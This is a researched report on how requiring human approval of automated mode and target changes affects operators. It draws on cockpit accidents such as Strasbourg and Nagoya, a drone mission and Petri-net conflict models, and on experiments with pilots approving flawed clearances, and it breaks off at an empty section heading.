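# Human approval of automated mode and target changes: effects on workload, vigilance and responsibility

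## What it means for automation to need approval

An approval requirement prevents an automated system from changing what it is doing until a person agrees. For example, an airliner's autopilot stays at cruising altitude until a pilot allows it to descend, a fleet of drones follows its old plan until the operator accepts a new one, and a software agent (a program that carries out long tasks for its user) stops before it sends a payment. Most of what researchers know about such requirements comes from cockpits and from experiments in which one operator supervises several unmanned vehicles.

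The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a book on air traffic control, gives the usual argument for keeping a person in this position, which is that no technology or designer can foresee every situation in a complex environment, so the operator's experience and judgement have to cover the rest. That argument would also justify an operator who only watches and steps in when something goes wrong. An approval rule further requires the operator to answer before every change of a certain kind, including the many changes that are fine.

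### The supervisor's five roles

The person who gives approval usually works as a supervisor. Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, described supervisory control as the human work of starting, watching and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. For example, a pilot sets an altitude on a panel, and computers move the control surfaces to reach and hold it.

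Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, divided the operator's work into five roles. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) lists them in the order they typically occur in. The operator plans a course of action, teaches the machine (gives it instructions), monitors what it does, intervenes if it needs correcting, and learns something for next time.

*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes how a flight crew supervises automation when a ground controller clears the flight to a new altitude. They plan by working out which autopilot setting and entries to use, and they teach the automation by making those entries. They monitor the flight displays and intervene when the aircraft strays, when the task ends or when the automation signals that it needs help. They use what they learn in the next plan.

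This list has no separate role for approval. The closest item is the machine's request for help, but answering a request involves nearly all the roles at once, because the pilot has to remember the plan, know what instructions the machine has already been given, and have watched closely enough to know what it is doing now. Chen and colleagues point out that how much an operator needs to monitor and intervene depends on how well they planned and instructed. By the same reasoning, a vague instruction at the start probably leads to more requests later.

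### Modes, targets and the Strasbourg crash

An approval request concerns a change of target, a change of mode, or both. The target is what the automation is meant to reach, such as an altitude or a rate of descent. The mode determines how the automation behaves and how it interprets the operator's inputs, so the same number entered on the same knob can mean different things in different modes.

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 flying from Lyon to Strasbourg, France, hit a mountain during its approach, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The captain had correctly worked out that the published approach called for a 3.3-degree descent. Pilots used the same knob and display window to set a descent target in either of two autopilot modes. The number meant degrees in flight path angle mode and hundreds of feet per minute in vertical speed mode. According to *Airbus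 A320-111*, an account of the crash by the American aviation regulator, the FAA, the two settings differed on the display by a decimal point: "-3.3" for the angle and "-33" for a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute, about four times the normal rate for that approach, and hit the ground within a minute.

The crash often serves as a textbook case of mode confusion. Olson, for one, presents the misreading as settled fact and gives the intended angle as 3.0 degrees. The official inquiry was less sure. In the French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the investigating commission wrote that it could not establish the reason for the descent rate with any certainty. It held that the autopilot was "almost certainly" in vertical speed mode, and it kept three explanations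 for how the number got there:

- The crew believed the autopilot was in flight path angle mode, because they had forgotten to switch or had pressed the wrong button, one that changes the altitude reading between metres and feet. The commission called this quite probable.
- The captain knew that vertical speed mode was active but mechanically dialled the figure from his own briefing. The commission called this quite probable too.
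- The control panel was faulty. The commission thought this very improbable, though it could not exclude it.

So the Strasbourg crew may have mistaken the mode, or they may have known the mode and entered the wrong target. Either way neither pilot caught it, although the vertical speed reading had turned amber and stayed amber for roughly the last forty seconds. (The display has since gained two zeros in vertical speed mode, so that the same entry now reads "-3300".)

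No approval rule applied that evening, and unless the panel was faulty, the crew dialled the target themselves. But anyone who has to approve a change can make the same mistake, since a person who reads the number without the mode does not know what they are agreeing to. Under either of the two likelier explanations, the captain would probably have said yes to a prompt asking him to confirm "33", but might not have if it had said 3,300 feet per minute.

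### Agreement, veto and notice afterwards

Engineers often use a ten-level scale to describe how much a machine may do alone. The scale goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. At level 1 the human does everything, and at level 10 the computer acts alone and ignores the human. Human approval falls in the middle of the scale. The wording below follows the National Research Council's printed version.

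| Level | What the machine does | What is left to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Suggests one course of action | Carrying it out, or not |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves | Agreeing or refusing beforehand |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Stopping it within that time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the operator | Dealing with the result |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only on request | Asking, then dealing with the result |
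| 9 | Acts, and informs the operator only if its own program calls for it | Finding out, perhaps |

In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, Billings (1991) of NASA named and defined two ways of managing automation. Under management by consent, the automation works on its own towards the goals it is given, but it needs its manager's consent before it begins a new phase of flight or certain critical procedures. The system's rules determine which changes count as critical. Under management by exception, the automation can perform every action the mission requires and does so unless the pilot objects.

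Management by consent is level 5. Management by exception is harder to place. It fits level 6 best, because the machine goes ahead unless somebody stops it, but level 6 also guarantees the operator a warning and some time to react, and Billings's definition guarantees neither. His example is the flight management system, the computer that flies a route from a stored plan, which will carry on through the whole mission unless the pilots give it a different goal. An inattentive pilot may learn of a turn only when the aircraft banks, which is closer to level 7. The operator's power to veto an action under management by exception therefore depends on how much notice the system gives.

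In this report, a device runs by exception if nobody had to agree before it began to act. Billings once suggested that the idea of consent, taken to its logical end, could cover even the yaw damper of an older aircraft, which steadies the nose continuously, because the pilots can switch it off. That use of the word is too broad for this report.

His clearer example is the A320, which will not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot enables it. Billings knew of no earlier instance of management by consent in aircraft automation. In his view, it keeps pilots involved, lets them know what the system is about to do, and allows them to stop an action that is wrong for the moment. He added that the consent must be informed, and he thought more basic research was needed to learn how to keep it from becoming perfunctory.

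A level on the scale describes one decision, and seldom a whole machine. The A320 needs the pilot's permission to descend, but it also has limits on bank angle and pitch that the pilot cannot exceed, except by switching off part of the flight control computers or by flying below the values at which the limits cut out. A machine in the middle of the scale can also be complex. Chen and colleagues use a later form of the scale that applies specifically to choosing a decision or action, and treats gathering information, analysing it and carrying out the action as separate stages. A system could gather and analyse data without human help and still need a person's approval at level 5.

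### One approval cycle

A flight computer might monitor the wind at the destination and propose a different landing runway when the wind shifts. The computer and the pilot go through the same steps for each proposal, and each step can fail in a different way.

1. **The automation detects a reason to change.** Here, the wind has turned. The data may be old, or a sensor faulty, and then the pilot gets a request that should never have come up. The opposite failure is quieter. If the computer misses the shift it makes no request at all, and an approval rule offers no help, because it guards against unwanted changes and does nothing about missing ones.

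2. **It forms a proposal.** The computer works from the goals and data that people gave it earlier, and their mistakes can lie dormant. Olson notes that navigation data entered before the aircraft leaves the gate may have no effect on the flight until many hours later. A proposal can also contain more than it appears to. In some real flight computers, Olson reports, a change of landing runway deletes all the altitude restrictions already stored for the descent, and pilots often miss this because they do not expect it. A pilot who agreed to "new runway" would have agreed to that as well.

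3. **It alerts the operator.** The alert has to reach a person who may be talking to a controller or, after some hours of quiet flight, hardly looking (the ability to catch rare signals tends to fall with time on watch, an effect that psychologists call the vigilance decrement). Olson finds that cockpit automation often gives feedback too faint to draw the eye, and that the details may sit on a page several menus down, which the pilot must first remember exists.

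4. **The operator examines the proposal and answers.** Looking is no guarantee of seeing. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error on it, because the page was a clutter of similar numbers. The pilot may also lack the time to check, or may say yes out of habit. And a sound judgement can still end in the wrong answer through a slip of the hand, much like the wrong-button explanation for Strasbourg.

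5. **The change goes ahead, or the operator refuses it, or the default applies.** Even a correct approval can go astray between the button and the machine. The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's commission learned of an A320 control panel with a fault of the kind that could pass the autopilot a different value from the one on display. It caused three abnormal reactions in flight some eight months after the Strasbourg crash. Such faults are very rare (the commission knew of only this one in more than a million flying hours), but they are a reason to keep watching after saying yes. A refusal carries its own risk, since the operator may turn down a change that the flight needed.

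If the operator does not respond, automation under management by consent changes nothing, while automation under management by exception goes ahead with the change. Changing nothing is only as safe as the present course. An aircraft that stays at cruising altitude until a distracted pilot approves the descent will reach its destination too high to land.

### Goals set beforehand, control taken afterwards

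Approving an automated change is different from setting the automation's goals in advance or taking over once it has acted, though people sometimes call all three "human control".

Billings uses the term "management by delegation" for cases where a pilot gives the autopilot a heading and an altitude. The autopilot follows those directions unless it cannot carry them out. The pilot has authorised a result and the steps normally needed to reach it, and will not see each step before it happens. An approval, by contrast, covers one particular change, and the operator gives it when the change is due, in light of the current situation. The distinction is not always clear, because an operator who agrees in advance to any new route that saves fuel has set a goal, even if the button is labelled as an approval.

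An operator who takes over does so when the machine is already acting. The operator has to notice that something is wrong, work out what the machine is doing and undo it while it carries on. Olson describes a case from April 1994, when the copilot of an Airbus A300-600 approaching Nagoya, Japan, accidentally engaged the go-around mode, which abandons a landing and climbs away. The autopilot trimmed the nose up while the pilots pushed it down to continue the landing. They never worked out what was opposing them, and the autopilot's design at the time did not let them override it by force on the controls. The aircraft pitched up almost to the vertical, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. Researchers use the term "automation surprise" for events in which automation does something its operator did not expect or cannot explain. A prompt to confirm the new mode might have let the crew resolve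 the problem in a second or two, though a busy crew might also have confirmed the mode without reading the prompt.

Olson points out that pilots cannot manually fly an instrument landing in very poor visibility, so a crew who dislike what the autopilot is doing can only give it new instructions and wait to see whether it follows them.

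## The operator and the automation as two cooperating agents

At Nagoya, the pilots and the autopilot were acting on the aircraft in opposite directions. Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, in *What the heck is it doing?* (2012), analyse such situations as a problem between two agents. An agent, in their sense, is anything that can choose an action and carry it out on the shared machine. The pilot is an agent, and so is the autopilot, because it makes some mode changes without the pilot's prior consent and sometimes despite the pilot's actions.

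This thin notion of agency does not require the autopilot to understand anything or to have intentions. It lets an analyst describe the possible moves of both sides in the same terms and look for combinations that go wrong. In this picture, an approval rule means that certain moves the automation could otherwise make alone require both agents.

### Three kinds of conflict

Pizziol and colleagues define a conflict as the execution of actions that are incoherent for the system as a whole: one action tends to take the system to a state Sa, another tends to take it to a state Sb, and Sa and Sb differ. Each action may make perfect sense under the plan of the agent behind it. The incoherence also has to matter, for safety or for the mission, before they count it as a conflict. They distinguish three kinds:

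- In a **logical** conflict the goals contradict each other. An aircraft is at 4,000 feet, and one agent's goal is 6,000 feet while the other's is 2,000.
- In a **physical** conflict the goals are independent of each other, but they become incompatible because both need the same limited resource. One agent handles the climb and another the turn, and the engines do not have enough thrust for both.
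- In an **epistemic** conflict, or conflict of knowledge, the agents share a goal but have different information. Both are to bring the aircraft to 5,000 feet. One has the present altitude as 6,000 feet and starts down, while the other has it as 4,000 and starts up.

Approval requests work well for the logical kind, since an operator who sees an unwanted target can refuse it. They work less well for the physical kind, because a request to climb may not include the turn that the climb will disrupt. They don't help in the epistemic example, because both agents would agree to "go to 5,000 feet" and still pull the aircraft in opposite directions.

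Automation surprises are mostly conflicts of knowledge, and Pizziol and colleagues concentrate on those.

### How a Petri net exposes a conflict

A Petri net is a diagram of the states a system can be in and the events that move it from one to another. Circles, called places, stand for states, and a token in a place means the state holds. Bars, called transitions, stand for events such as a switch of mode. A transition can fire only when every place with an arrow leading to the transition has a token. Firing removes those tokens and puts new ones in the places the outgoing arrows lead to.

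Let M(p) be the number of tokens in place p, F(p,t) the number that transition t takes from p, and B(p,t) the number it adds to p. Transition t can fire only if M(p) ≥ F(p,t) for every place p, and after it fires, each place p holds M(p) − F(p,t) + B(p,t) tokens. In the nets that Pizziol and colleagues use, a transition may also have to wait for an outside event, such as the aircraft reaching an altitude.

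Suppose a device should go from state S1 to state S2, and the operator and the automation each have a token that marks the state they take the device to be in (for an autopilot, a value in memory). The shared transition T2 requires both tokens to be in S1 and moves both to S2. The designer has also included a transition T1, which the automation can fire alone and which moves only the automation's token.

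| Situation | Automation's token | Operator's token | Can T2 still fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | S1 | S1 | Yes |
| After the shared change T2 | S2 | S2 | It has done its work |
| After the hidden change T1 instead | S2 | S1 | No, because one of its input places is empty |

In the last row, transition T2 is dead. The device has already changed state, the operator's token is still in S1, and no event the operator is waiting for will move it. A computer can search a large net for dead transitions, so they are a practical warning sign for designers. The obvious alternative is to list every way an operator's beliefs could differ from the facts, which Pizziol and colleagues consider hardly possible.

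### The MD-88 that lost its altitude limit

The first case comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) gives the altitudes and times.

On the MD-88, the autopilot's pitch mode determines how the aircraft climbs, for example at a fixed vertical speed or at whatever rate keeps the airspeed constant. A separate setting, altitude capture, stops the climb at the target altitude on the dial. Unless capture is armed, the climb has no limit. Near the target altitude, the autopilot switches by itself to a pitch mode for levelling off smoothly, and this switch disarms capture.

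The crew were at 2,100 feet after an abandoned landing, and a controller cleared them to climb to 5,000.

| What happens | Who acts | Pitch mode afterwards | Capture afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The captain dials in 5,000 feet and a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute | Pilot | Vertical speed | Armed |
| Passing 4,000 feet, the captain presses the airspeed button | Pilot | Airspeed | Armed |
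| Three seconds later the aircraft comes close to its target | Autopilot | Levelling off | Disarmed |
| A tenth of a second later the captain turns the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute | Pilot | Vertical speed | Disarmed |
| The aircraft reaches 5,000 feet | Nobody | Vertical speed | Disarmed |

"Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said as the aircraft passed through its target altitude. He pressed the altitude hold button, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet while a voice warning repeated. He was wrong about the cause. Altitude capture had armed, but the autopilot had then replaced it with the levelling-off mode, which the captain had unknowingly cancelled.

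In the Petri net, reaching the target altitude should fire a transition into altitude hold. That transition needs a token in either "capture armed" or "levelling off". The autopilot had just emptied one of those places and the captain had emptied the other, so the transition could not fire and the autopilot's side of the net was stuck.

According to Rushby's *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, the only cue on the display was a small window changing from "ALT" to blank. The captain turned the wheel a tenth of a second later. Nobody can read a display and stop a hand movement in that time, so a brighter notice would probably have come too late to stop him, though it might have helped him recover sooner. Requiring his consent before the levelling-off began would not have helped either, because he had already asked for 5,000 feet, and a slow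 answer would itself have let the aircraft climb past it. A prompt when he turned the wheel, asking whether he meant to cancel the altitude limit, might have been useful.

Rushby also describes a repair that doesn't involve asking the pilot a question. Leveson and Palmer had proposed that capture stay armed until the aircraft is holding the altitude. Pilots plausibly assume that an armed limit stays armed until they reach it, and the change would make that assumption true. But repairs of this sort are easy to get wrong. Rushby and colleagues used a computer to search for any sequence of events that would make a model of the autopilot diverge from a simple model of a pilot's expectations. The search found the original surprise in a fraction of a second. It then found another in a version meant to correct the first, and one more in a further correction.

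Pizziol and colleagues leave out the model of expectations and use only the pilot's actions. They therefore do not have to guess what the pilot is thinking, but their net does not represent a pilot who misunderstands the manual.

### The drone that moved on in the rain

Ressac is an unmanned research helicopter belonging to Onera, the French aerospace laboratory. In July 2011, a team was testing the helicopter's planning software when something unexpected happened. The drone was to fly to waypoints alpha (phase 1), beta (phase 2) and gamma (phase 3), in that order. The mission had a pilot at the ground station and another in the field, and a safety pilot could take over at any time with a switch that cut off the automation. The software could not read that switch.

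1. Ressac flew towards alpha. The software's token and the crew's token were both in phase 1.
2. It began to rain, and the safety pilot took over by hand. The crew's side of the net moved from normal autopiloting to emergency manual control. Nothing changed on the software's side.
3. While bringing the drone in to land, the safety pilot happened to fly over alpha. The software registered the waypoint and went on to phase 2. It also issued the message that should have advanced the crew's procedure.
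4. That message had no effect. The matching transition on the crew's side needs a token in normal autopiloting, and the safety pilot had left that state.
5. The rain stopped, and the safety pilot handed control back. Ressac headed for beta, while the crew expected it to carry on to alpha.

About a dozen other team members were present, but nobody worked out what the drone was doing. They took its behaviour for a failure and "began to panic", as Pizziol and colleagues put it. In the net, the crew's token was stuck in phase 1 because the message that alpha had been reached would not be repeated.

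The software had no record that a person was flying, and the crew did not know that the plan had advanced. Pizziol and colleagues class the phase change as hidden from the crew, but the software did issue its usual message, which arrived when the crew were no longer following the procedure that gave it meaning.

### Sharing the decision or informing the other agent

The problem in the small net above is T1, which moves one agent's token but not the other's. A designer can fix this by deleting T1, so that the device changes state only through T2, which needs both agents. The agents then share the decision, which for the automation's changes amounts to management by consent. Alternatively, the designer can keep T1 and add arrows so that it moves the other agent's token too. The automation then still acts alone but informs the operator.

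If the decision had been shared, Ressac would have stayed in phase 1 until someone on the ground agreed to phase 2. Better information would have meant alerting the crew to the phase change in a way they would notice even during manual flight, perhaps with a reminder when the safety pilot handed back control.

Pizziol and colleagues warn that the added arrows are reliable only between machines, because a person can miss or misread a message. They represent this possibility with a "pseudo-firing", after which the human's token has no definite place. In the fuller version, the operator may have understood the message (S2), noticed nothing (S1) or drawn some third conclusion (S3).

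An experiment in *Authority management in human-robot systems* (Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, 2010) gives a sense of how often messages fail. Fourteen people each steered a ground robot by hand while trying to identify a target. At a critical moment the experimenters simulated a failing battery, and the robot began returning to base. On the screen, the battery icon went from green to orange, the mode indicator blinked and changed from "manual" to "supervised", and "Return to base" appeared in green. Ten of the fourteen kept trying to identify the target. The robot continued its return regardless of the conflict over its controls.

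An eye tracker recorded where the participants looked. Seven of the ten who failed looked at one or two of the alerts, so looking at an alert was not enough to understand the change. All four who understood looked at the battery icon and at least one other alert. Only one of the ten who failed looked at the battery icon, and that person looked at no other alert. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people need to know why a change happened as well as that it happened.

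Training does not remove the problem either. In *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014) built an autopilot for a flight simulator and used a Petri net to find three transitions that could leave the pilot's side stuck. They then put ten pilots, with between 55 and 12,000 hours of flying experience, through all three. Beforehand, each pilot had to recite the autopilot's logic correctly at least twice and then practise for an hour, which included explaining and recovering from these same three situations.

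- **An unwanted climb.** A controller ordered the pilots to level off beneath another aircraft. Because they were close to the maximum speed, the autopilot climbed at 1,000 feet per minute instead. Of the nine pilots who met this situation, eight flew through the altitude, and in the debriefing all eight said they had noticed neither the change of mode nor the climb. (By the experimenters' own scoring, one of them had reacted to it at the time.)
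- **A silent disconnection.** A jet stream pushed the aircraft briefly over its speed limit just below its target altitude, and the autopilot disconnected. The overspeed alarm took priority and suppressed the disconnection alarm. All ten pilots noticed that something was wrong, since they were watching the altimeter, and seven corrected it in time.
- **A descent that stopped.** The aircraft came close to its speed limit while descending. The autopilot's protection called for a climb, which contradicted the lower target altitude, so it levelled off. Nearly everyone noticed, but only one of the nine who met this situation corrected it and only one said he had understood it. The others believed that the autopilot had failed.

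The experiment did not vary the order of the situations, and workload differed between them, so the results cannot show which design flaw is worst. But the experiment does separate noticing a change from understanding it. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe tested understanding alone by asking 202 airline pilots to explain five unexpected events in cockpit automation. The share of complete and correct explanations ranged from 19% to 86% across the events.

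A conflict can also make the operator less able to take in a message about it. In *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, Tessier and Dehais (2012) describe a vicious circle in which an unexpected change starts a conflict, and the operator focuses so narrowly on resolving it that they miss the alarms that would explain it.

### Agreeing without understanding

Sharing the decision seems to avoid these problems if, as the diagram assumes, whoever takes part in a change knows what it is. The operator cannot miss a change that waits for an answer, and in the diagram the shared transition always moves both tokens. Pizziol and colleagues state the assumption in their 2014 paper: pilots are aware of their own actions, know the autopilot's logic and understand its feedback.

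The MD-88 case shows what happens when the assumption fails. The captain made the change back to vertical speed mode himself, rather than just approving it, and still did not know that it removed his altitude limit. A person could at least as easily approve a change without knowing its effects.

In their 2014 paper, Pizziol and colleagues call this pattern a side effect. A single action changes two variables, with both agents' tokens moving together for variable A but only the autopilot's token moving for variable B. The runway change that deletes a flight's stored altitude restrictions fits this pattern exactly. A pilot who approves the new runway shares in that decision, but the request for approval does not reveal that the restrictions will be lost.

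The shared transition therefore needs the uncertain token too. After a "yes", the automation is in S2, but the operator may be in S2, in S1 (having pressed the button from habit) or in S3 (having agreed to something else). Sharing the decision has one advantage. If the operator misses a request, both stay in S1, whereas after a missed notice the automation moves to S2 and the operator remains in S1. But a careless "yes" is recorded as agreement, and neither the automation nor a supervisor who later reads the log has any sign that something is wrong.

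One way to narrow the gap is to require a response that is hard to give without understanding. HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated cars, used what its engineers called interlocked transitions. When the car needed the driver to take over, the automation gave a warning and kept control until there were clear signs that the driver had taken over, such as hands on the wheel together with force on the wheel or a pedal. If there were no such signs, the car brought itself to a safe stop. Force on the wheel is better evidence than a tap on a screen, but it shows only that the driver is steering, not whether the driver has seen an obstacle ahead.

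### Joint intentions and dependencies

In the early 1990s, computer scientists working on teams of software agents asked what acting together requires. Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, compare ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in ordinary traffic act at the same time and coordinate by following signs and rules, but they are not a team. Drivers who decide to travel as a convoy have a joint intention in addition to their individual intentions.

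Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, set out the theory in a formal logic of belief, action and time. Its central idea is joint commitment, which requires the members of a team to be aware of how the group effort is going and to care about it. The theory also predicts what members will often have to tell each other. For example, a convoy driver who learns that the road ahead is closed cannot turn off without telling the others, because they are still relying on the plan. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Philip R. Cohen and Hector J. Levesque's Teamwork*, emphasizes that members need mutual knowledge of each other's intentions and the ability to communicate when the activity is over.

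Both sides of the Ressac mission fell short of this standard. The safety pilot abandoned the plan, but the software received no information about this. The software completed a phase, but its message did not reach anyone who could use it. After a notice, the automation has no evidence that the operator knows about the change, whereas an answer to a request gives it some evidence, however weak, and so comes closer to mutual knowledge.

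A more modest view treats coordination as managing the dependencies between activities. It requires no theory of intention, only an understanding of what each activity needs from the others and what would disrupt it. Martin, Schreckenghost and Bonasso (2004), in *Augmenting Automated Control Software to Interact with Multiple Humans*, built this kind of coordination for a NASA system that turned waste water into drinking water and ran largely unattended. Technicians still had to do some jobs by hand, such as blowing out the film of microbes that slowly clogged the tubes. That job could push the tube pressure outside its normal range, and the control software would ordinarily respond by shutting equipment down.

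In their design, a technician first asks the software for permission to do a named job. The software identifies which subsystem the job affects and locks it against conflicting jobs, or locks the whole plant if the job affects several subsystems. It then puts valves and pumps into the right state, suspends the automatic shutdowns if necessary, and reports that the technician can begin. This reverses the usual approval rule, because the software approves the person's action. The automation did not yet have to request a lock, though the designers planned to add this requirement. The locks were coarse because the designers had no detailed models of what people do in manual jobs.

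The HAVEit work classified these arrangements using four concepts: ability, authority, control and responsibility. Ability is the means and skill to perceive, decide and act. Authority is what an agent is allowed to do, and control is actually influencing what happens. Responsibility raises its own legal and psychological questions. It should not exceed authority, and authority should not exceed ability. For example, an operator with two seconds to approve a new route has the authority to decide but probably lacks the ability.

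The scheme also separates the authority to control something from the authority to change who controls it. In normal driving, a HAVEit car could steer and brake, but it could only propose a different division of work for the driver to accept or reject. In an emergency that left the driver no time to react, the car could take more control without asking, though the driver could still override it. The system therefore used management by consent for most changes, but not for urgent ones.

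Confusion over who has control leads to two kinds of breakdown. If the driver relies on the automation while the automation is set to leave the task to the driver, nobody is driving. If the operator and the automation both act as though they have control, they work against each other, as happened at Nagoya. Tessier and Dehais trace this kind of conflict to each agent having the right to take a resource from the other at any moment, which lets them keep taking it back indefinitely.

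### Is the automation a teammate or a tool?

Some researchers doubt that an autopilot can be a partner. Drivers in a convoy care whether the others arrive and notice when somebody drops behind, whereas Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues concede in *Coactive Design* that flight automation shares responsibility with people while being completely unaware of them. Tessier and Dehais add that designers often treat the human as an infallible last resort, so the machine has no model of what the operator can do or is attending to. The operator therefore has to notice and repair any breakdown in cooperation, and calling the machine a teammate may hide this. Sheridan, in *Automation as alien*, observes that engineers promote automation to pilots and controllers as a friend or even a saviour, while it has made life harder for the specialists who must get it to work with real people.

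Johnson and colleagues reply that a partner needs several separate abilities, which designers can build. They ask that a partner be aware that its work depends on someone else's, consider this when deciding what to do, and be able to give and receive help. Each team member needs only enough of these abilities to handle the points where its work and another member's depend on each other. For example, if the operator needs to know the machine's status, the machine must be able to report it, and if the operator can help with navigation, the navigation software must accept outside guidance.

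Some evidence suggests that automation surprises are better understood by looking at the operator and the automation together. The field study *Models of Automation surprise* compared two explanations, one based on errors in an individual's thinking and the other on how people and equipment jointly make sense of a situation. Its data fitted the second well.

The objection is right about the autopilots in the cases above. None of them detected that its operator was confused, and a person who treats such a machine as a colleague is likely to expect help it cannot give. The objection applies less clearly to a software agent that can hold a conversation with its user. But it does not undermine the two-agent analysis, which needs only two parties that can both change the same machine. An approval rule does not require the automation to be a colleague either. The automation has to stop and wait,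 which is a small part of the work of coordination, and the operator still does most of the rest.

### A bolting robot that waits after every step

*Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot built on this pattern. It tightens the bolt on a clamp that joins two pipes, a common maintenance job in plants where radiation keeps people away. The robot approaches the bolt, identifies its position, fits the tool over it, tightens it, turns back slightly to release the tool, and retreats. It stops after each of these six steps while an operator checks the camera picture, a three-dimensional model, and the force and torque readings. The operator then lets the robot proceed, has it repeat the step, or takes over by hand with a device that transmits the forces on the tool.

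Every step is thus a shared transition. Pagliara and colleagues also tested what happens when the operator approves a step wrongly. They gave the robot a bolt position that was off by about 4.3 centimetres and scripted the operator to miss the error and approve it. The robot set off for the wrong place, but the operator saw the problem on the camera, stopped the robot and fitted the tool by hand. The operator's ability to watch and intervene after approving the step protected the job.

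A mistaken approval also has less serious consequences when the robot's arm is compliant, meaning that it gives way when it meets resistance. In separate tests with a misaligned tool, the arm hit the bolt with a peak force of about 50 newtons when compliant and 163 when rigid. The rigid arm triggered a safety stop in all 20 trials, while the compliant arm never did.

The design has limits that affect what an approval means. Within a step, either the robot works while the operator watches, or the operator has full control, so the operator cannot make small adjustments to the tool while the robot continues. The operator validates a tightened bolt from the torque and the camera picture, but a joint can pass both checks and still fail a later leak test.

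The same experienced operator also controlled the arm manually in 20 trials and tightened the bolt in 19 of them. In the other, the arm ran into itself without the operator realising, although the interface displayed its full posture. Handing over control took between 3 and 10 seconds, which is acceptable for a stationary pipe but would be too long for an aircraft about to pass its target altitude. Pagliara and colleagues simulated the vision system and decided in advance that the operator would approve the wrong position, so their tests do not measure how often an operator would have caught the error before approving it.

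## Whether the operator can judge what is proposed

To find out how often people approve bad proposals, researchers have to give some to skilled operators and see whether they refuse them. Olson and Sarter (2001) did this with airline pilots in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, and the pilots often failed to notice that anything was wrong.

### Thirty pilots and eight descents

Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while air traffic control sent them clearances, which are instructions or permissions to fly a certain route, altitude or speed. The automation needed the pilot's consent before it acted on a clearance. Each descent contained a different conflict, in which either the clearance was unsuitable or the automation was about to carry out a good clearance badly.

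The clearances came by data link, as digital messages instead of speech. In *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, Olson and Sarter (1999) also varied the time pressure, whether the display used text or graphics, and "gating", the automatic loading of a clearance into the flight computer.

The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially when short of time, and so neither refused the change nor corrected it. They did worse when the fault was in how the automation would carry out the clearance, and worst when the automation did more than they expected. In the same experiment, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the right computer page missed the error on it, even though they had done what an approval rule requires.

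Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, also found that poor detection was associated with high trust in air traffic control and with low trust in the automation. A pilot who trusts the controller might read a clearance less critically. The effect of distrusting the automation is harder to explain. Perhaps these pilots attributed odd behaviour to a malfunction and looked no further, since some pilots in the experiment did try to troubleshoot an autopilot that was working properly.

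Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on their current aircraft were the least likely to notice the automation's errors, so detection did not improve steadily with experience. Olson suggests that these pilots had forgotten some of their initial training and did not yet have enough experience to make up for it.

### Conflicts in the goal and in how the automation carries it out

Olson and Sarter divide conflicts into two groups. In a goal conflict, the clearance requires something the flight should not or cannot do. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is acceptable, but the automation carries it out in a way the pilot does not expect or want.

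| Conflict | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: inappropriate | The clearance contradicts a regulation or another constraint on the flight | A speed above the legal limit for that altitude |
| Goal: impossible | The clearance contradicts the aircraft's present state | An instruction to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft |
| Implementation: too little | The automation leaves something out | It loads a new route without the speed limit that came with it |
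| Implementation: too much | The automation adds something | It changes the runway and deletes the altitude restrictions |
| Implementation: otherwise | The automation does the task in an undesirable way | It starts down much later than the pilot would |

(The impossible descent and the deleted restrictions come from Olson and Sarter's work. The other examples are illustrations.)

A pilot can find a goal conflict by comparing the clearance with the rules, the weather or the altimeter. That comparison does not reveal an implementation conflict, because the clearance itself is acceptable. To find one, the pilot has to know what the flight computer should do with the clearance and then find out what it will do. Olson and Sarter attribute their results to problems with both steps. Pilots had difficulty predicting the system's behaviour, and its feedback was too poor to correct them.

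The runway change mentioned earlier shows how this happens. Suppose an aircraft is descending towards runway 27 Left. The controller has told the crew to cross one point at 10,000 feet and the next at 6,000, and both restrictions are in the flight computer.

1. The controller moves the flight to 27 Right, the parallel runway a few hundred metres away.
2. The pilot selects 27 Right in the flight computer and checks that the display has the correct runway and a sensible path to it. It has both, so the pilot accepts the change.
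3. The computer deletes the two altitude restrictions along with the old approach.
4. The aircraft continues down without them and crosses the first point at the wrong altitude. The controller still expects it at 10,000 feet and may have put other traffic below.

The designers included the deletion because the computer cannot determine whether a new runway also calls for a new descent profile, and it cannot prompt the pilot for the answer. Many runway changes reverse the direction of landing, which may make the old restrictions unsuitable. On the Boeing 757 and many other Boeing aircraft, the designers therefore assumed that the pilot would want to build a new profile. That assumption is wrong when the flight only moves to a parallel runway.

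This makes the side effect hard to learn from experience. The deletion is harmless or useful after most reversals of direction, so a pilot could make many before one caused trouble.

### Why extra actions escape notice

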